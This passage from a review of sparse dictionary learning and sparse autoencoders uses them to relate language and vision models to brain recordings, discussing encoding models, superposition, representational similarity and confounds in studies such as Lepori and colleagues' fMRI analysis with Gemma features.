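Experiments on brains can use only a limited number of stimuli, which makes it hard to separate features that usually occur together. Photographs of surfing nearly always show the sea, for example, so a component that responds to them may represent either surfing or the sea. Ba suggests studying puzzles, games and play, which have clear rules but leave an animal more freedom than a typical experiment.

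Recording a modest sample of neurons may be enough if each feature is spread across many of them. But if each neuron represents only one feature, a dictionary fitted to a few hundred neurons could look complete and still omit most of what the area represents.

Researchers also rarely intervene on a component they have found in a brain. Tolooshams and colleagues showed that one component of the dopamine response follows reward size, but they didn't suppress it to see whether the mice learned differently. Suppressing it would be difficult because the same cells signal both salience and value, a fraction of a second apart.

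Even without such experiments, DUNL's results support the claim that dictionary learning is a useful tool for both brains and artificial networks. They provide little evidence about whether brains learn sparse dictionaries, because the sparsity comes mainly from the experiment. The code for the whisker recordings has about 16 events per trial because the device moved the whisker 16 times, and it would be just as sparse if every neuron in the thalamus responded to every movement. In the study of POYO+, the researchers set the number of active units.

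To test for superposition in the brain, researchers would have to recover more features than there are recorded neurons and confirm those features with new stimuli. Klindt and colleagues came closest by comparing single neurons with weighted sums, but their comparison needs a control for noise. One could average many repeated responses from each neuron and see whether the weighted sums keep their advantage.

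## Comparing brains and artificial networks through learned features

A dictionary can link brains to artificial networks even if nobody fits it to a brain. A researcher fits it to the artificial network, then asks which of the learned features predict people's brain responses to the same text or pictures. This requires an encoding model, like the one Wu and colleagues fitted to macaque neurons. Here it predicts each voxel's response, y, as a weighted sum of p features of the stimulus:

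y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_p f_p + b

The weights usually come from ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the squared weights, so that the model is less likely to fit noise.

The features can come from any source. In one example from the tutorial *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*, people labelled every two-second block of a film with categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The weights on such labels are easy to interpret, but someone has to choose the labels. A language model's activations need no labelling and predict brain responses to language well, but a single activation is usually hard to interpret.

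Sparse features might be both accurate and readable, like the word vectors that Murphy and colleagues tested on brain scans in 2012. Güçlü and van Gerven did something similar for vision in *Unsupervised Feature Learning Improves Prediction of Human Brain Activity* (2014). They learned sparse features from unlabelled photographs, then used them to predict the responses of single voxels and to identify which photograph a person had seen.

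### What dense features hide

Zeng and Gallant (2025), in *Disentangling Superpositions*, argue that superposition makes the weights on dense features impossible to interpret with confidence. In the example with three atoms in the plane, suppose one voxel responds only to dogs, while another is suppressed by balls and cars and unaffected by dogs. If the three features vary independently and by the same amount, a regression on the two neurons' activations gives both voxels the same weights, (2/3, 0), because d1 equals −d2 − d3. A regression on the sparse code, with features ordered as dogs, balls and cars, gives the first voxel weights of (1, 0, 0) and the second (0, −1, −1).

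Zeng and Gallant converted dense word vectors into sparse, non-negative codes and used these to predict fMRI responses to spoken stories. The codes predicted the responses as well as dense features and separated overlapping brain maps for time, space and number.

A larger dictionary gives the regression more features to choose from, but scans provide few data points. When features outnumber stimuli, many different sets of weights fit the data equally well, and the result depends on the penalty. Sparse weights are easier to read than dense ones, but the data may not determine them any better.

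### Two hundred sentences and the features of Gemma

Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) provide the most detailed test in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*. They used recordings of eight people who heard 200 varied sentences, three times each, in a 7-tesla MRI scanner. They ran the same sentences through Gemma-2-2B and averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence. They also included each sentence's average surprisal, which is high when the model gives the words low probability. Surprisal is a common measure of processing difficulty, so including it separately shows whether a voxel's response depends on anything more than difficulty.

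Lepori and colleagues compared the 2,304 dense activations of one layer with the features of two sparse autoencoders, a JumpReLU autoencoder with about 16,000 features and a Matryoshka autoencoder with about 32,000. For each voxel, they selected a few features using a regression with the absolute-value penalty of sparse coding, then set the features' weights with a ridge regression. The scores account for how much each voxel's response varied when the person heard the same sentence again.

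Earlier work on these recordings had found two main dimensions in the responses, one running from easy to difficult sentences and the other from concrete to abstract ones. Lepori and colleagues took 20 voxels per person from each end of each dimension. In all four groups, the Matryoshka features predicted responses about as well as the dense activations, with an average of only 18 features per voxel. The JumpReLU features did somewhat worse.

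For voxels that respond to difficult sentences, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as surprisal combined with any set of features. For voxels at the concrete and abstract ends, good predictions also required features. A feature for places and scenes had a negative weight in 156 of the 160 "abstract" voxels, and one for emotions and relationships had a positive weight in 144. These weights agree with what researchers already believed about the voxels, which is reassuring because the regression selected from tens of thousands of features.

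The list of features for any one voxel is less reliable. When Lepori and colleagues split the sentences into two halves and repeated the selection, the share of features common to both lists averaged only 24% for abstract voxels and 19% for concrete ones. The frequency of each leading feature across all the voxels in a group was much more stable, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85 between the halves. Interpreting a group of voxels is therefore safer than interpreting a single one. Another autoencoder might also have produced different features, since dictionaries fitted to the same network often don't match.

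### Voxels that respond to people

Some voxels responded reliably to sentences but followed neither dimension. Most of them were hard to predict from any features. But among 160 such voxels, Lepori and colleagues found 32 for which the features that predicted one voxel also predicted the others, with the same signs. These features included emotions and relationships, people taking part in events, and possessive pronouns such as "his" and "their".

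They then looked for the same ten features, with the same signs, in 1,490 other voxels from anywhere in the left hemisphere. Five of the eight people had more than three voxels that matched at least seven of the ten signs. In those five, 143 of the 178 matching voxels (80%) were in an area at the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that other studies associate with thinking about other people's minds. Of the 86 voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs, only 20 (23%) were in that area.

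This is a good example of a dictionary producing a new hypothesis. The location gives the hypothesis some independent support, since the search did not use anatomy. But the pattern was unclear in three participants, and nobody had tested which parts of these participants' brains respond to reasoning about minds. The voxels might instead respond to people in general.

### General features predict best

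Lepori and colleagues also studied five left-hemisphere regions that support language. Surprisal alone did relatively well in the frontal regions. Features added the most in the anterior temporal region and the least in the middle frontal gyrus, and this contrast also appeared in two other data sets, one of people reading 1,000 sentences and one of people listening to nine stories.

The Matryoshka autoencoder's nested dictionaries order its features from general to specific. Its first 128 features, about 0.4% of the total, predicted activity in the brain's language regions better than all the other features combined. Lepori and colleagues take this as a sign that brains and language models correspond more deeply than prediction accuracy alone would imply.

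Two aspects of the experiment could also produce this result. Each voxel pools the activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons, so specific features may average out, as Lepori and colleagues acknowledge. Each model also learned from only 160 sentences before predicting responses to the other 40. With so few examples, it is much easier to pick useful features from 128 candidates than from more than 30,000, where many will fit the training sentences by chance. Lepori and colleagues checked that thousands of specific features were active on the sentences, but the difficulty of choosing among them remains. Testing random sets of 128 specific features would help, as would recording responses to many more sentences.

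### Stories, electrodes and a joint dictionary

In *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) ask why the middle layers of language models predict brain responses best. They fitted autoencoders with 16,384 features to layers of GPT-2 XL and autoencoders with 32,768 features to layers of Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4 sorted the features into types, such as semantic and syntactic, and two people checked a sample. The brain data came from eight people who each listened to about six hours of stories. The table gives the average correlation between predicted and actual responses at layer 24 of GPT-2 XL.

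| Features in the encoding model | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All features | 0.304 |
| Semantic features only | 0.285 |
| Random features with the same total variance as the semantic ones | 0.213 |
| Random features, the same number as the semantic ones | 0.198 |
| All features except the semantic ones | 0.189 |

The share of semantic features also peaked at this layer, at 41%, so Guo and colleagues conclude that the middle layers do best because they are richest in meaning. This explanation is less clear-cut because the remaining features, shown in the last row, still reach more than 60% of the full correlation, which suggests that many properties of a story vary together.

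They then divided the semantic features into five kinds and used earlier neuroscience to predict which kinds would do best in which of five brain regions. They report that seven of the 25 pairings were significant and that six of these were among the ten they had predicted, an overlap that would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. But elsewhere in the paper they name eight significant pairings, all of them predicted. They also report that removing the semantic features lowered the squared correlation by 0.14, which is impossible because the full model's was only 0.092. Both results need checking before anyone relies on them.

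Functional MRI is too slow to separate the responses to successive words. In *Back to the Feature*, Kleinman and Goldstein (2026) used electrodes inside the skull to record from people listening to a story. The dimensions of the artificial network's dense activations that predicted the recordings looked much the same across brain regions and times. After a sparse autoencoder separated the activations into features, the features that predicted activity in the superior temporal gyrus differed from those that predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus. The predictive features also differed before and after the start of a word.

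This seems to conflict with Lepori and colleagues' finding that the language regions share most of their predictive features. In their data, features chosen for one voxel predicted voxels in other regions almost as well as voxels in the same region (0.50 versus 0.51). Electrodes may reveal timing differences that fMRI blurs. Alternatively, a sparse regression may choose almost arbitrarily among correlated features, so two regions could get different lists even if either list would work for both. Testing each region's list on the other, as Lepori and colleagues did, would help decide between these explanations.

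These encoding models can find only features that the language model has. *Crosscoders Identify Shared or Specific Features* removes this limitation by decomposing brain responses and a language model's activations into a joint set of sparse features. It labels each feature as shared, specific to the brain or specific to the model, based on how much it helps predict each system. The features specific to the brain could show what language models lack, which appears in an encoding model only as unexplained variance.

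### The same features can look different

Researchers often compare two systems without identifying their features. In representational similarity analysis, they measure how similar each system's responses to the two stimuli in every pair are, then correlate the two systems' sets of similarities. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) show in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* that this method can give a low score to two systems with identical features.

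Suppose two networks each use two neurons to represent "dog", "ball" and "car". In the first, a dog produces the response (1, 0), a ball (0, 1) and a car (−1, 0). In the second, the responses to the ball and the car are swapped. If each network is shown one object at a time, the overlaps between its responses are as follows.

| Pair | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Dog and ball | 0 | −1 |
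| Dog and car | −1 | 0 |
| Ball and car | 0 | 0 |

Each network's activity identifies the object perfectly, and a sparse code with non-negative weights would be the same for both. The networks look dissimilar when compared by the correlation between the two columns, which is −0.5.

In general, if x = Dz, the overlap between the responses to stimuli i and j is

xᵢ·xⱼ = zᵢᵀ(DᵀD)zⱼ

so it depends on the overlaps between atoms as well as on the features. Liu and colleagues prove that when the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the similarity score for two systems with the same features depends only on their two matrices DᵀD. If both systems have m neurons and arrange n features at random, the score is about m/(m + n). With 1,000 features and 100 neurons, that is only 0.09. Predicting one system's neurons from the other's by linear regression suffers in much the same way.

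The scores can even misrank pairs of systems. In simulations, two systems that shared only some features could score higher than two that shared all of them if the second pair had fewer neurons. A brain area could therefore appear to match a large model better than a small one simply because the large one compresses its features less. Liu and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why larger models tend to look more alike.

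Sparse autoencoders trained on the simulated activity recovered most of the lost similarity, provided there were enough neurons for compressed sensing to work. Liu and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on activations from the image models DINO and CLIP. For most pairs of models and layers, one model's sparse code predicted the other model's activations better than the first model's raw activations did. But some improvement was likely even without superposition, because they had trained the autoencoders to reconstruct both models' activations from either model's code, and each code had twice as many entries as the raw activations.

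It isn't clear how much this affects comparisons with brains. The argument assumes that the two systems arrange their features in unrelated ways, but Liu and colleagues note that some features, such as faces, seem to have dedicated neurons in many individuals and species. They also leave open whether the result applies to brain recordings.

The encoding models partly test whether superposition in a language model hides features that the brain uses. If it does, sparse features should predict brain responses better than dense activations do. Lepori and colleagues, and Zeng and Gallant, found that sparse features predicted them only about as well. In vision, however, *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* reports that replacing an image network's neurons with sparse codes improved predictions of brain responses. The difference may arise because fMRI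 responses to language depend mostly on a few general features, which may suffer little interference. If so, superposition would matter more for measurements that can detect specific features.

### Do readable neurons have counterparts?

Another approach is to compare individual neurons. Zhou and Klindt predicted from their theorems that neurons that are easier to interpret should have closer matches in another system, and they tested this on both the macaque recordings and artificial networks.

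They compared each of four image networks, two older convolutional networks and two transformers, with the other three. In all 12 comparisons, more interpretable neurons had better matches. The relationship was weaker in three small language models, GPT-2, Pythia-70M and TinyLlama, which they tested on the 100,000 most common single words in Wikipedia. Single words can't reveal neurons that depend on context, so this test may understate the relationship.

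In the macaques, by contrast, neither correlation was statistically significant (0.158 with p = 0.099, and 0.135 with p = 0.31). Even a clear result would need a control for noise, since a neuron that responds unreliably is harder to interpret and also correlates less with every other neuron.

Noise can't explain the result in image networks, which give the same response to an image every time. But a neuron that detects something obvious, such as grass, will be easy to interpret and will probably have a counterpart in any network trained on photographs. The test supports the idea that networks converge on some of the same features, but it doesn't show that they do so for the reasons in the theorems. It also compares brains only with other brains and artificial networks only with other artificial networks, so it doesn't show that brains and artificial networks share features.

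### Shared features or shared stimuli

An encoding model can predict a voxel's response from a feature whenever the two vary together across the stimuli, whether or not the brain represents that feature. Lepori and colleagues found that one of the two features that most often predicted responses in the language regions is active only on the first token of a sentence. Because they averaged features over tokens, its value falls as the number of tokens rises. If its activation is 12, its average is 1.2 in a sentence of ten tokens and 0.8 in one of 15. All their sentences had the same number of words, so those with more tokens contained rarer words, which the model splits into several tokens. The feature probably predicts brain responses because rare words are harder to process. The brain can't literally share this feature, because it has no tokens.

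Other features may mislead in less obvious ways. The feature for emotions and relationships, for example, also responds to informal speech. If the informal sentences in an experiment are mostly emotional, a voxel that responds to only one of these properties will still appear to match the feature. Lepori and colleagues showed that features from the wrong sentences predict poorly, which rules out chance as an explanation but does not rule out this confound.

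Readable features don't have to come from inside a network. *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience* used a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about story passages as features. Answers to 35 questions predicted brain responses with an average correlation of 0.097, which is 13.9% better than a much larger set of word features. The questions work because they capture properties of the stories that matter to a listener, which does not imply that the brain itself represents stories with these 35 features.

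The success of general features fits this explanation well. Any system that understands stories has to keep track of people, places and emotions, so activity in both brains and language models will vary with them. The two do represent some of the same things, but this is little evidence that they represent them in the same way. The sparsity in these studies comes from an autoencoder fitted to the language model. A voxel's response could be the same whether a few of its neurons were very active or many were slightly active, so these studies can't show whether the brain's own code is sparse.

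Höfling et al. (2026) suggest in *Only Brains Align with Brains* that standard measures of alignment may be good enough to find models that predict neural activity, but that claims that a model and a brain compute in similar ways may need stronger evidence, such as showing that the model reproduces the pattern of similarities between brain regions.

Better stimuli could settle some of these questions. Lepori and colleagues suggest designing sentences to activate particular groups of voxels. Sentences that are emotional but formal, or informal but unemotional, would show whether a voxel responds to emotion or informality. Researchers could also fit the same encoding models to features from untrained language models, which can be interpretable too. If those features predicted brain activity equally well, the match could not depend on anything the language model had learned.
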